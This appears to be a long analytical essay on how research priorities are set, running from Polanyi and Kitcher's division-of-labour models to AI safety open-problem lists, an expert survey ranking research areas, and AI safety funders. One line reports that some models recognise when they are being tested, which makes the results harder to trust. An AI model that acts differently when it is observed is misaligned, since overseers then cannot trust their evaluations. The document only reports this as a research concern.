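Polanyi supported his case with a priority-setting exercise from the summer of 1945, almost two decades before the first decadal survey. The University Grants Committee, which advised on state money for British universities, worried that the universities were following fashion and neglecting some important subjects. It asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to list subjects that deserved preference. Polanyi helped the Society's chemists draw up their list, which he found "vague and trivial".

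A year later, the Society sent the lists to the heads of the universities, with seven recommendations for new schools of research. This seems to have had almost no effect. One recommendation called for a strong school of analytical chemistry, yet nobody at Manchester ever mentioned it to Polanyi.

Polanyi concluded that a central authority can't improve on the way promising fields emerge by themselves. The episode supports only the narrower conclusion that a list with no money attached had little effect. It doesn't show that the neglected subjects were unimportant, and the account comes from someone who had opposed the exercise from the start.

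Michael Polanyi preferred that universities hire the most eminent person they could attract, whatever the subject. Manchester had done this with four successive professors of physics, including Ernest Rutherford, and each worked in a branch that was rare at the time. This record is impressive, but it comes from one chair that Polanyi chose as an example. The rule also does little for a subject that has no eminent scientists because nobody has funded research on it. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes the warnings about outside influence seriously but argues for more moderate conclusions.

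### How ambition can divide the work

Scientists who are free to choose their own approach may all choose the same one. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens used simple economic models to work out when scientists would divide themselves among different approaches instead. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. Everyone agrees that method I is more promising than method II, so every sensible chemist uses method I, and if that method is wrong, they never find the structure.

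A ruler who could assign the chemists would put some on the less promising method. In one version of the model, the chance that a method succeeds with n chemists is:

Chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here, p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly extra chemists help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both work, so their chances add up. With N chemists in all, the best number to put on method I is:

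n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.1, and the maximum chance of success is 60% for method I and 30% for method II. The formula gives 53 chemists for method I, just over half, even though it is twice as promising, because once a few dozen people are using it, another one hardly raises its chance of success.

Kitcher then replaces the ruler with a prize for whoever finds the structure. Everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning, so a method becomes less attractive as more chemists use it. In this example, chemists stop switching when 68 use method I and 32 use method II.

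| How the chemists choose | Method I | Method II | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the more promising method | 100 | 0 | 60.0% |
| A ruler assigns them | 53 | 47 | 89.4% |
| Everyone tries to win the prize | 68 | 32 | 88.7% |

Selfish chemists do almost as well as those directed by the ruler and much better than high-minded ones. This supports Polanyi's belief that science can organise itself, but scientists need both freedom and a reward that is worth less to each of them as more people pursue it.

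The prize can fail to draw people to another method when that method needs a critical mass. In Kitcher's other version of the model, the first few people add little, progress then speeds up, and eventually extra people stop helping. Suppose each method needs 30 chemists to reach its full potential, and all 100 are using method I. Each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. A chemist who moved alone to method II would have about a 0.1% chance, so nobody moves. If eight moved together, each would have about a 0.66% chance, so all eight would gain.

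Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can take a whole team along. A themed call could do the same by paying several groups to start at once. This is a strong argument for some coordination, but the whole field doesn't have to follow one plan. The funder still has to pay enough, since Myers found that scientists need a lot of money to move even slightly from their past work.

Credit in real science resembles the prize, because the first person to make a discovery gets it and anyone a week behind gets almost none. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this rule helps society by distributing scientists efficiently among research programmes, particularly when a second success adds little to the first.

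The argument depends on the first discovery being right. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022), a paper on how science rewards its members, makes this objection to Strevens, drawing on evidence about how well published findings replicate. If a first result may be false, a second team's work can be valuable even though it brings little credit. In the three-funder example, the second £10 million spent on question A might likewise be worth more than 40 if it shows whether the first study's answer was correct.

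The pursuit of credit can also draw too many scientists to one subject, as Strevens discusses in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013). He notes that the National Science Foundation and other agencies try to move scientists into neglected areas, but calls their power "minuscule" compared with that of an imaginary superintendent of all science. On that view, even a funder that acted on a priority list would only adjust how scientists are distributed across subjects, which depends mostly on other factors.

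Both models also assume that scientists know what everyone else is doing. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested this assumption with a computer simulation of 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project. When each scientist could see all the others, they divided themselves well, with most on the harder project. When each could see only those within 12 units on a map 35 units wide (about 37% of the area), most chose the easier project. Below 7 units (about 13% of the area), nobody chose the harder one.

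The simulation exaggerates the problem because its scientists behaved as if the colleagues they couldn't see didn't exist. Real scientists know they have unseen competitors, though Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that scientists could estimate how many. Fewer simulated scientists also ended up on the wrong project when they could all see one another but disagreed about how hard the projects were. Between 1% and 7% did so, depending on how much they disagreed.

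These results suggest that funders could benefit considerably from sharing information, even without agreeing on a ranking. In Polanyi's jigsaw analogy, too, the helpers can coordinate only if they can see the table. A shared database of current grants, like the one built in the pandemic, lets each funder see which subjects are crowded and still use its own judgement. Differences between researchers also help, and the review *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* attributes many of the benefits of divided labour to them.

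A priority list might also work by changing what earns credit. Kleinberg and Oren show in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* that a scientific community can produce more overall when some questions bring more credit than they seem to deserve, because the extra credit changes which projects scientists choose. A well-known list could do this for a neglected question if hiring committees and journals noticed it. Viola (2015) points out in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that trained scientists find it hard to switch methods, so institutions can influence the division of work most efficiently when they train and recruit new ones. By that reasoning, a funder might achieve more by funding studentships on a listed priority than by trying to persuade professors to switch to it.

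### Why telescopes and small grants are hard to compare

The coordinated plans for telescopes and accelerators have a much better record than the separate lists in health. But the two groups are buying very different things, so the better record does not necessarily mean that health researchers should copy the astronomers.

A telescope is indivisible, since half of one is useless. Suppose the three funders could also build an instrument that costs £30 million and yields 300 units of benefit, but only once complete. No funder can afford it alone, and the best they can do separately is still 220 units. Pooling their money would raise the total to 300, a gain of 80. They would need a joint contract for this one instrument, but could keep making all their other funding decisions separately.

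Most research in health and computing is done in smaller projects. A typical children's cancer grant would cover only a tiny fraction of the Roman telescope's cost. A funder can support one small study, look at the results and then decide on the next. Independent choice by funders works best in these conditions, because a sound idea needs support from only one of them.

The number of funders also matters. Because NASA has few other funders to coordinate with, a decadal survey mainly coordinates the astronomers seeking money. A health priority list has the harder task of getting many funders with different aims to act on the same priorities. The surveys' success is therefore poor evidence that a better list would bring those funders together.

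Astronomers may also accept a ranking more easily because those who wanted a different telescope can often use the winning one, whereas a laboratory that studies tumour DNA gets nothing from a grant for research on hospital food. Fields with enormous machines and a single buyer have to plan jointly to build anything, so some of the success that seems to come from planning may come from the conditions that made planning necessary.

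The size of a project and the number of possible funders are probably better guides to how much coordination it needs than its field. Astronomers also apply for small grants to analyse data, and a drug trial that needs 6,400 patients is nearly as indivisible as a telescope. Alzheimer's research at NIH combines many modest grants with one dominant public funder and a coordinated plan.

### What a fair comparison would need

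A fair comparison of decadal surveys and health priority lists would match projects of similar cost, in fields with a similar number of funders, and use the same measure of success for both. People usually judge a decadal survey by whether agencies built what it recommended, and a health list by whether grants fell under its priorities. Neither measure shows whether the money produced more knowledge than it would have without the plan. To find out, researchers would need to count useful answers per pound, and account for the work the plan displaced and the time scientists spent making it.

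The most convincing study would compare joint and separate funding decisions by the same funders. A group of charities could randomly assign several dozen research questions of similar size either to a joint plan or to each charity's separate judgement. They could then compare duplicated studies, neglected questions and eventual answers in the two groups.

Such a trial could detect a difference as large as the one in the second worked example. By the formula used earlier for drug trials, it would need about 43 questions in each group to distinguish a 2.7% rate of complete misses from a 21.6% rate. If the charities followed the same expert opinion half the time, the rates would be 16.4% and 25.8%, and the trial would need nearly 290 comparable questions in each group, which is more than most fields have to assign.

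The charities would also need to know which approach had been sounder, and that can take decades. In the 1920s and 1930s, apparently rigorous calculations indicated that no force was strong enough to move continents. Kitcher notes that a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift anyway. Most geologists did not accept that continents move until the 1960s, so anyone who assessed du Toit's research after ten years would probably have judged it a waste of money.

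## How AI safety's lists of open problems are made

AI safety researchers study how to stop AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction, or the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. They test what these systems can do, try to train them to behave as intended (often called alignment), and develop ways to monitor and correct them once people are using them.

The field's priority lists are usually lists of open problems, in which researchers describe what nobody yet knows how to do. Most began when a few authors who knew the literature wrote down what they thought was missing, without a survey or a vote.

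### The early lists

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published a list of research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the list, which covered economics, law and ethics as well as computer science. They grouped the technical work under verification, validity, security and control. The institute opened a grant programme the same month, so it could also fund work on the priorities it had published.

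*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) was written by six researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah. They chose five problems that researchers could start experimenting on straight away, and used a cleaning robot as their running example. One problem was how to stop the robot from knocking over a vase because nobody had told it not to. Another was how to supervise it when people have time to check only a little of its work.

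*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues, described four broad problems: making systems cope with unusual or hostile conditions, monitoring the systems, aligning them, and reducing dangers in their surroundings, such as cyberattacks. Two of the colleagues, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 list.

By 2024, most attention had moved to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, by Usman Anwar and colleagues, set out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions.

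None of these lists ranked its problems or estimated what it would cost to solve them. One advantage over a typical Top 10 in health is that the authors explain at length why each problem matters and how someone might start on it. Health charities often have to organise workshops to add this detail to a Top 10. But a list by a few authors doesn't show how many other researchers would have chosen the same problems.

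### How Singapore's list came together

Singapore's government tried to produce a list that a much larger group could accept. On 26 April 2025, it brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries. They included people from the United States and China and representatives of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Euronews (2025). The result, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), came out on 8 May.

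The exercise had a political purpose as well as a scientific one. Tegmark, who helped write the list, told Euronews that an international AI summit in Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". He thought the Singapore government was clever to show that they do agree.

The organisers could publish within two weeks because a committee of eight scientists had done most of the writing before the meeting. Its members included Russell, Tegmark, two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI. The committee started its draft from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Bengio chaired and 33 governments backed. It combined the report with 13 other frameworks, including Anwar and colleagues' list and documents from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and two government bodies.

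The committee sent the draft to everyone attending, then revised it several times in response to written comments and discussion at the meeting. This reverses the order of a James Lind Alliance partnership, which starts by asking people for questions. Participants in Singapore could point out a missing topic, but the committee and the existing literature had already supplied the structure. A concern that no researcher had written about would have had little chance of being included. *The Singapore Consensus* doesn't report how many comments the committee received or which ones it accepted, so readers can't tell how much the participants changed the draft.

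The list covers technical research on general-purpose AI, such as chatbots and the agents built from them, and leaves out research on policy. It has three areas:

- **Risk assessment:** measuring how likely and how severe a system's harms could be
- **Development:** specifying how a system should behave, building it to do so, and checking the result
- **Control:** monitoring a system after release and intervening when something goes wrong

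Under each topic, the authors summarise what researchers can do now and suggest what they should work on next. They also identify "areas of mutual interest", research that rival companies or countries could share without giving up much of an advantage. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but cooperate on safety information. This may be the most useful part of the list for a government deciding what to study jointly with a rival.

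### What changed in a year

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a short announcement from Singapore's AI safety institute, describes the list as "a living document". More than 100 people from 13 countries met on 18 and 19 May 2026 to discuss an update, which came out in July. All eight members of the original committee stayed on, and six people joined them, including a Singaporean official and a representative of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

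The most visible change is a fourth area, societal resilience, which covers how society can prepare for harm from AI and recover from it. In 2025 this was a short part of the control area. The authors made it a separate area because incidents over the following year, including cyberattacks and a sharp rise in sexual images made without consent, showed that prevention wasn't enough. They also moved research on tracking AI systems across the economy into it.

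Several other subjects became more prominent:

- **Agents:** These systems carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. The 2025 list had a paragraph on how to identify them online, while the 2026 edition has a section on the institutions they need and a companion report on managing their risks.
- **Open-weight models:** Anyone can download and modify these, so their developers can't enforce safeguards after release. The 2026 edition estimates that they are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models.
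- **Unreliable tests:** Some models now recognise when researchers are testing them, which makes the results harder to trust.
- **AI overseeing AI:** Developers increasingly use AI systems to check other AI systems, and people may struggle to verify the checks.

The 2026 edition also acknowledges that researchers already knew how to prevent some of the past year's incidents. A James Lind Alliance partnership would take such a problem off its list and try to get the answer to the people who need it. The 2026 edition instead suggests studying why companies don't apply known safeguards, and argues that technical research needs strong policies alongside it. A funder could easily miss this and pay for another technical solution to a problem that already has one.

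The update describes new research and new dangers, but it doesn't report how much money went to the topics on the 2025 list. The COVID-19 roadmap had a public tracker within a month of publication, and decadal surveys get a formal review halfway through the decade. Singapore's list has reached its second edition with neither a tracker nor a formal review.

### Agreement on what belongs, not on what comes first

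Neither edition ranks its topics, estimates their cost or assigns them to anyone. The 2026 edition comes closer to setting priorities. It names work that the year's events made especially important, and a note for policymakers groups the most urgent research under seven headings, from cyberattacks to loss of control over AI. But the note includes more than 30 research directions and doesn't help a funder who can afford only five choose among them.

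The authors acknowledge that contributors disagreed about how to prioritise the research, so their consensus is about what belongs on the list. This is much easier to agree on than a ranking, as the World Health Organization's very long lists showed.

The organisers hope that the 2026 edition can "inform research funding", but funders are not obliged to respond. Contributors to the 2025 list took part as individuals and did not necessarily speak for their employers. Two worked for research funders, the American philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, but the list contains no promise of money from either.

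*Strengthening global AI safety*, by officials from the Singaporean agency that helped to run the meeting, describes the aim as "a practical, shared research agenda". The list is shared, and the exercise is not purely separate, because a government convenes it and keeps the list up to date. The list would be more practical if a group of funders went through it and agreed who would pay for what. An unranked list might still be the most that scientists from rival countries and companies could agree on, and it gives them a common vocabulary for discussing joint work.

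### A survey that ranks research areas

The same month, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to fill this gap with *Expert Survey*, which asked AI researchers to score 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Some of the team worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. The team took most of the areas from Anwar and colleagues' list, then revised them after consulting about 15 experts.

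The team invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written the papers it used as examples of each area. Fifty-three took part between December 2024 and March 2025, about one in ten. They chose the subjects they knew and said how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area, on a scale from 1 to 5:

- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems, and applying the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of economic damage.
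- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The team then multiplied the two average scores:

Promise = average importance × average tractability

The highest possible score is 25. The table shows the top five and bottom three of the 76 areas that received enough ratings.

| Rank | Research area (simplified) | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People rating importance |
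|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting what new abilities larger models will have | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
| 2 | Testing whether models could help with weapons of mass destruction | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Testing models for deception and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 5 | Testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
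| 74 | Why very large models can work better than theory predicts | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3 |
| 75 | Why training methods favour some solutions over others | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

Practical testing and monitoring scored well, as did research on how several AI systems behave together. The theory of how AI systems learn came last. The three people who rated this theory had chosen it as something they knew about, and still gave it low scores. This is evidence that experts weren't favouring their own subjects, but only slight evidence, because there were so few raters.

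Multiplying the importance and tractability scores penalises a low score more than the CHNRI method's averaging does. Controlling access to AI models scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, while measuring the uncertainty of a model's answers scored 3.75 on both. Both areas average 3.75, but their products are 13.06 and 14.06, so controlling access ranks 44th and measuring uncertainty ranks 35th.

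However, the product doesn't measure how much harm each dollar would prevent. The numbers stand for degrees of agreement, and someone who strongly agrees (5) doesn't expect five times as much benefit as someone who strongly disagrees (1). The top area's score is about 4.5 times the bottom area's, but a funder can't conclude that the top area is worth 4.5 times as much money.

The two-year, $10 million test also disadvantages research that needs more time or money. O'Brien and colleagues therefore list separately some areas that experts thought were important but hard to advance on that budget. Many involve securing AI systems and the computers they run on, and the team suggests larger programmes for them, lasting two to five years.

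### How far to trust the ranking

The 53 respondents would have been about enough for a stable ranking, by Yoshida's estimate for the CHNRI method, if each had scored every area, but the average area received only about five assessments. The top area scored a perfect 5 for importance because all three people who rated it strongly agreed with the statement. If one of them had chosen "agree" instead, the area's overall score would have been 19.83, placing it third.

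Even the area with the most ratings has an uncertain rank. Sixteen people rated this area, research on finding abilities that earlier tests had missed, and they agreed unusually closely. It ranked sixth, with a score of 18.59. A rough calculation from the spread of their answers gives a margin of error of about 1.6 either way, which covers scores from roughly third to sixteenth place. The survey is useful for distinguishing the top of the list from the bottom, but it is little help in deciding whether to fund the fourth area before the tenth.

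Here too, experts disagreed in ways the averages don't show, most of all about designing AI systems so that people can prove they are safe. Twelve people rated the importance of this work at 3.92 on average, and it ranked 45th. Some clearly thought it was among the best things to fund, while others thought it nearly useless.

The ranking's most serious gap is the 29 areas the team dropped because too few people rated them, including every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. The team had sent 45 extra invitations to experts in subjects with few responses, without much success. The absence of these areas therefore doesn't mean that experts thought they were unimportant. The definition of importance may also have discouraged some people, since a biased hiring system can do a great deal of harm without causing any deaths.

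The report's published top 15 is supposed to include only areas that scored at least 4 for both importance and tractability, but by the report's own figures, two of the 15 scored below 4 for tractability. Applying the rule strictly would replace them with one area on transparency and communication protocols and another on reflecting the values of different groups.

The team also recommends that funders support tools for "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check. It cites high promise and strong agreement among experts, but the five areas in that category ranked between 32nd and 69th. The recommendation may refer to the monitoring of AI agents, which ranked fourth, but a funder who followed it as written could put money into some of the survey's less promising areas.

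Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area a 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues consider this a strong signal for funders. The result suggests that experts see useful work to pay for, but researchers in any field would probably say that another $10 million would help.

### Where the lists agree and differ

| List | Who made it | Method | Ranked? | Costed? | Funder committed? | New edition |
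|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute priorities (2015) | Three researchers, for a non-profit | Authors' judgement, with comments from others | No | No | In part, through the institute's own grants | None |
| *Concrete Problems* (2016) | Six researchers at companies and universities | Authors' judgement | No | No | No | None |
| *Unsolved Problems* (2021) | Four researchers at companies and a university | Authors' judgement | No | No | No | None |
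| *Foundational Challenges* (2024) | A large, mostly academic group | Literature review and authors' judgement | No | No | No | None |
| *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) | An expert committee convened by Singapore's government | Synthesis of earlier lists, then comments from participants | No | No | No | July 2026 |
| O'Brien and colleagues (2025) | A think tank and other researchers | Survey of 53 experts | Yes, 76 of 105 areas | Only a uniform $10 million per area | No | Proposed |

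Nearly all the lists include the problems of making systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions and supervising systems that can do more than people can easily check. The two lists from 2025 also emphasize testing for dangerous abilities and problems that arise when several AI systems interact.

The agreement among these lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because they aren't independent. Anwar and colleagues' list was a source for both the Singapore draft and the survey. Russell and Tegmark worked on the 2015 list and the Singapore list, which both use the engineering terms "verification" and "control". Steinhardt and Hendrycks also contributed to the Singapore list after working on earlier ones. If these researchers had all overlooked the same problem in 2015, later lists could easily have omitted it too.

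The clearest disagreement is about theory. *The Singapore Consensus* includes mathematical proofs of safety and the theory of how an ideal AI agent would reason, but the nearest equivalents in the survey ranked 54th and 59th. These results are compatible, since a topic can be worth listing without being the best use of the next $10 million, but they would lead funders to very different decisions.

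The survey's categories are also narrower than Singapore's. Both lists cover interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Survey respondents ranked checking and applying interpretability methods 13th and tracing individual features and circuits inside a model 60th, though they disagreed a lot about the latter. A funder could support either kind of work and claim that it matches the Singapore list, much as almost any study fit the broadest children's cancer priority.

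The scope of the lists has also shifted. The 2015 list included law and economics, which the 2016 list dropped to focus on experiments. Anwar and colleagues brought social questions back. The Singapore list and the survey both excluded policy research, although the 2026 edition of the Singapore list partly reversed this by including an area on resilience.

### Whose views are missing

The people who write AI safety's lists of open problems mostly study or build AI. Of the 43 survey respondents who described themselves, 84% specialised in machine learning or computer science and 7% in public policy. Only one worked mainly for a government. The survey report recommends that future exercises also involve the public.

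Singapore's meetings had a wider mix of participants, including officials and civil society groups as well as scientists. Even so, the 2026 edition acknowledges that its authors drafted it in English and that contributors came from only some parts of the world. It cites estimates that 6.8 billion people don't use generative AI and 3.7 billion don't use the internet. AI may still affect these people at work or in their dealings with government.

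None of the lists involved an equivalent of the patients and carers in a James Lind Alliance partnership. The 2026 edition prioritises research on sexual images of children and on chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs, but its organisers didn't survey parents, teachers or people who had been through a crisis while using a chatbot. These groups might have asked for something different from better filters, such as faster help after an image has spread.

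Few members of the public could rate research on the inner workings of a language model, but whether to prevent rare disasters or common harms first isn't a technical question. The survey's definition of importance, in terms of deaths and economic damage, settled that question in advance.

Companies, by contrast, are well represented. Their staff know what the newest systems can do, often before anyone else, so a list made without them would probably be worse. Companies could also steer a list away from research that might lead to tighter rules, but the 2026 edition shows little sign of this. It calls for outside authorities to learn more about how companies use their most advanced AI internally.

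### How quickly the lists go out of date

The astronomers' and palliative care lists each lasted about a decade, but Singapore's needed a new structure after 14 months. The survey was becoming outdated before it was published, because a new kind of model, trained to reason at length before answering, spread while the survey was still open. O'Brien and colleagues note that this raised problems their list of areas didn't cover. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that the team had missed.

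Even a short delay can make a ranking less useful to funders, as one of the survey's dropped areas shows. Too few experts rated research on testing whether AI can automate AI research, so it received no score. By July 2026, the Singapore document described the use of AI inside AI companies as pervasive and called for measures of how much of their research it had taken over. A funder who relied on the 2025 ranking would have found nothing about this area.

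Broad problems last much longer than the details. Scalable oversight was one of the five problems in the 2016 list, and it keeps that name in the 2026 edition, though the example is no longer a cleaning robot. Which systems are dangerous, which tests still work and which problem is most urgent all change within months. The 2026 edition warns that better tests of dangerous abilities may be critical within several months, which is less time than many funders need to write a call, review the proposals and pay the winners. A list can therefore be a sound basis for a five-year programme on oversight even when it is a poor guide to which test to fund next year.

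O'Brien and colleagues would like to replace their survey with one that updates continuously. That would deal with the delay, but they would need many more people willing to answer. They needed ten weeks and several rounds of reminders to get 53 responses, and a continuous survey would have to keep experts coming back to rate the same areas.

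## What AI safety funders do with the lists

Most large funders of AI safety research write their own lists of what they want to pay for, and the field's open-problems lists have to compete with these. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year in funding, and that the total will soon pass $1 billion. At $1 billion, the average would be roughly $17–33 million per person per year.

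### Who pays

Hazell worked at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple gave more than $600 million to all causes in fiscal 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, and the largest share of their giving so far has gone to global health.

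The table shows some recent programmes. The funders supplied most of the figures. The sum for the Survival and Flourishing Fund comes from Shapira, who advises the fund (*URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, 2026), and the sums for Project Tailwind come from Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

| Programme | Source of the money | Recent sum | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
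| Project Tailwind | Coefficient Giving | Up to $2 million to develop an idea, up to $20 million to build an organisation | A call for founders, with suggested ideas |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer | $20–40 million in 2026 | Individual recommenders |
| The Alignment Project | Governments, companies and philanthropies | £27 million for 60 projects | A themed call with a published agenda |
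| AI Safety Fund | AI companies and philanthropies | More than $5 million for 11 grantees | Themed calls |
| Middle Powers and Transformative AI | Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures | About $10 million | A themed call on governance |
| Tinker safety grants | Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company | Up to $50,000 in credits per grant | A call with the company's own list |

Much more money may follow. The AI company Anthropic listed on the stock market in late 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth $75 billion at that price. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away about $112 billion more.

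*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His projection covers all causes and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If one-fortieth of that went to AI safety, it would be $1 billion a year, enough to double the total that Hazell expected AI safety grants to reach soon. Little of this money will arrive immediately, since many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

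### Grants tied to a published list

The Future of Life Institute received funding for its 2015 research priorities almost immediately. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in January, and in July it announced about $7 million for 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications. Tuna and Moskovitz gave the institute $1 million around the same time. The projects covered law, economics and autonomous weapons as well as computer science, about as wide a range as the list of priorities.

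A close match between the list and the grants is to be expected, since one organisation wrote the list and ran the competition. Few funders supported this kind of work in 2015, and some of the projects would probably not have gone ahead without the grants. But that would be an effect of Musk's gift rather than of the list, and he might have given the same sum for a call with a one-page description.

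Ten years later, Open Philanthropy published a call and a list together, planning to spend about $40 million in five months. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* groups the research under five headings:

- adversarial machine learning, which includes attempts to make a model misbehave
- sophisticated misbehaviour in language models
- model transparency
- trust from first principles
- alternative approaches to reducing AI risks

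A guide for applicants from Open Philanthropy (2025) describes 21 research areas. It marks the funder's favourites with a star and those that would need an unusually good proposal with a dagger. The guide advises applicants torn between several areas to avoid those with a dagger and ideally choose one with a star. Researchers can learn more about their chance of getting a grant from this rough ranking than from any of the community's unranked lists.

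The marks could also help measure the call's influence. If applicants proposed mostly starred topics, they may have changed their plans to suit the funder, or the funder may have starred topics that were already popular. Comparing each proposal with the applicant's earlier papers, as Myers did for scientists applying to NIH, would help separate the two explanations.

### The Alignment Project

The best-documented case is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. AISI published a research agenda, *Our priority research areas*, with the funding call. The agenda sets two goals: to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security even if they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them. It divides the work by discipline so that a mathematician or economist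 can go straight to the relevant questions.

The agenda has some of the same limits as the community's lists. It covers some areas in much more detail than others, which UK AISI attributes mainly to what its staff and collaborators had worked on. Applicants could also propose projects outside the agenda, and UK AISI suggested they look for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research.

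Researchers from 466 institutions in 42 countries sent more than 800 applications, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff judged each on its relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team. The timetable in UK AISI's *How to apply* allowed one week between the deadline and the first results. Staff invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants, about one in 13 of the original applications.

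By February 2026, when UK AISI announced the awards, new backers had raised the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. UK AISI has published the full list of awardees, so anyone could sort the projects under the agenda's headings. But a close match would mean little, because applicants had read the agenda before writing their proposals and staff had scored the proposals for relevance.

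One of UK AISI's grants went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are trying to make it easier to predict which solution a model's training will settle on. The theory of how training finds its solutions ranked last in O'Brien and colleagues' survey of experts. UK AISI may have funded something that experts consider unpromising, or it may have spotted something they undervalue. The survey is weak evidence against the grant because each of the lowest-ranked areas had only three raters.

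The Alignment Project's introduction to UK AISI's agenda describes a deliberate focus on areas that "the AI safety community currently underrates". A funder with that aim will match a community-wide ranking poorly, so a low match would show that it had carried out its plan. The grants may eventually help to show whether the community's judgement was wrong, and therefore whether the plan was wise.

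The same small group of people also often appears on different sides of the process. Yoshua Bengio helped to write the Singapore list and is one of the advisers on the Alignment Project's research focus. LawZero, a non-profit he founded, won one of the 60 grants and is developing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio's standing in the field could easily explain the award, but UK AISI didn't explain in its announcement how the reviewers handled such connections, and a public account would make the decision easier to trust.

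In February, UK AISI said that a second round of the programme would open in the summer. Later, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who moved into alignment for this call may therefore have to find their next grant elsewhere. In Myers's study, a targeted grant's influence on what its winner researched faded after four to five years, and the influence of a programme with only one round may fade sooner.

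### Whether a shared list adds anything

Funders use their own lists to show applicants what they can get money for and other funders what they should support. UK AISI says it publishes its broader, institute-wide agenda partly to motivate funding across the field. It also particularly welcomes proposals in its own priority areas for its Challenge Fund, which supports outside researchers.

Individual grantmakers sometimes take ideas from the community's lists. *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on*, a grantmaker's personal list, picks out a few directions from *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a paper by Bucknall, Reuel and others. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) cites a paper on open problems in managing the risks of open-weight models when it asks for safeguards that survive later changes to a model.

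In both cases, a list of open problems went from researchers to someone with money or influence over how it was spent. But the grantmaker had noticed that many AI safety researchers were already excited about technical governance. The paper may have created some of that excitement or been a convenient source for an idea already circulating.

Other grantmakers reject subjects that the community's lists favour. Tests of dangerous abilities did very well in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, but *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, by someone whose grants are mostly under $50,000, argues that such tests can provide warnings but can't solve the underlying problem, and that funders have greatly overinvested in them. It also rejects most work on interpretability, arguing that understanding how a model works will help people make it more powerful before it helps them make it safe.

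These arguments are serious, and tallying experts' answers in a survey can't settle them. A grantmaker who holds this view has good reason to ignore a community-wide ranking, particularly if larger funders already follow it.

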